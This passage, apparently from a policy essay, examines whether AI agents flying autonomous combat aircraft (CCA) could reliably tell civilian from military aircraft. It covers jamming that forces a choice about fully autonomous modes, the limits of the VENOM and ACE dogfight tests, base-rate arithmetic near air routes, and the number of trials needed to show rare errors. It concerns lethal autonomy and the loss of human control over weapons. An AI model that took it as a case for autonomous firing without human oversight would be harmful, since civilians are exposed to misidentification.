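An enemy who knows that CCA hold their fire when jammed can use a jammer to keep them from firing. Commanders will therefore want an autonomous mode, and adding one may take only a small software change, as Kendall's argument about the switch suggests. CSIS urges the United States to experiment with more autonomy now because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. But it also writes that no one has yet fielded complete autonomy on board, so its evidence for the urgency is mixed.

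VENOM can test how agents fight when jamming cuts them off from their wingmen, but it cannot reproduce the loss of human control, because the safety pilot sits in the jet and can stop the agent without a radio.

### From winning a dogfight to recognizing a civilian

At the July discussion, Kendall based his view partly on his 2024 flight. The two jets lost altitude as they turned, and when they reached their 10,000-foot floor, the AI climbed and resumed the maneuver. He concluded that the AI was already as good as the best pilots "at this at least".

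A jet can measure its altitude, but no instrument directly measures whether an aircraft is a lawful target. The agents that fought under ACE had the position of their only opponent and never had to decide whether to leave another aircraft alone. Their record in dogfights therefore doesn't show how well an agent would tell a military target from a civilian one.

Kendall's rifle range example has the same gap. He expects AI to be perfect at deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets, but the range's designers have already decided which targets are hostile. In a town, a person carrying a rifle might be a soldier, a police officer or someone surrendering.

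Civilians are usually easier to distinguish from combatants in the air. Airliners generally follow known routes and broadcast their identity, and few civilians fly near a battle. But Kendall himself notes that an autonomous air defense system can attack an airliner by mistake.

How often software mistakes civilian aircraft for military ones depends heavily on who is flying nearby. Suppose it correctly identifies 99 percent of military aircraft and 99 percent of civilian ones. Over a battlefield where 990 of 1,000 aircraft are military, it would correctly label about 980 of the military aircraft and mistake a civilian aircraft for a military one only about once in every ten such groups. Near a busy air route where only 10 of 1,000 are military, it would label about 10 military aircraft and 10 civilian ones as military. If it attacked everything with that label, about half the aircraft it attacked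 would be civilian, so good results over the battlefield would be weak evidence of safety near the air route.

The confidence Kendall set as a condition is also hard to reach for rare errors. If skilled people wrongly attacked a civilian aircraft in one of 10,000 decisions, testers would need about 30,000 realistic decisions without such an error to show that an agent did better. Simulation could supply that many decisions, but they would be realistic only if they included broken transponders, enemy deception and airliners off course.

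People also make mistakes when deciding whether to fire. Defense One reported that Kendall, while still secretary, admitted that US forces had made "some serious mistakes" in earlier conflicts by attacking when they should not have. A fair test would give people and agents the same difficult cases and count the errors each makes. It should also measure how the errors are distributed, because 150 CCA running the same software could all make the same mistake on the same day, while two pilots may judge the same unclear radar track differently.
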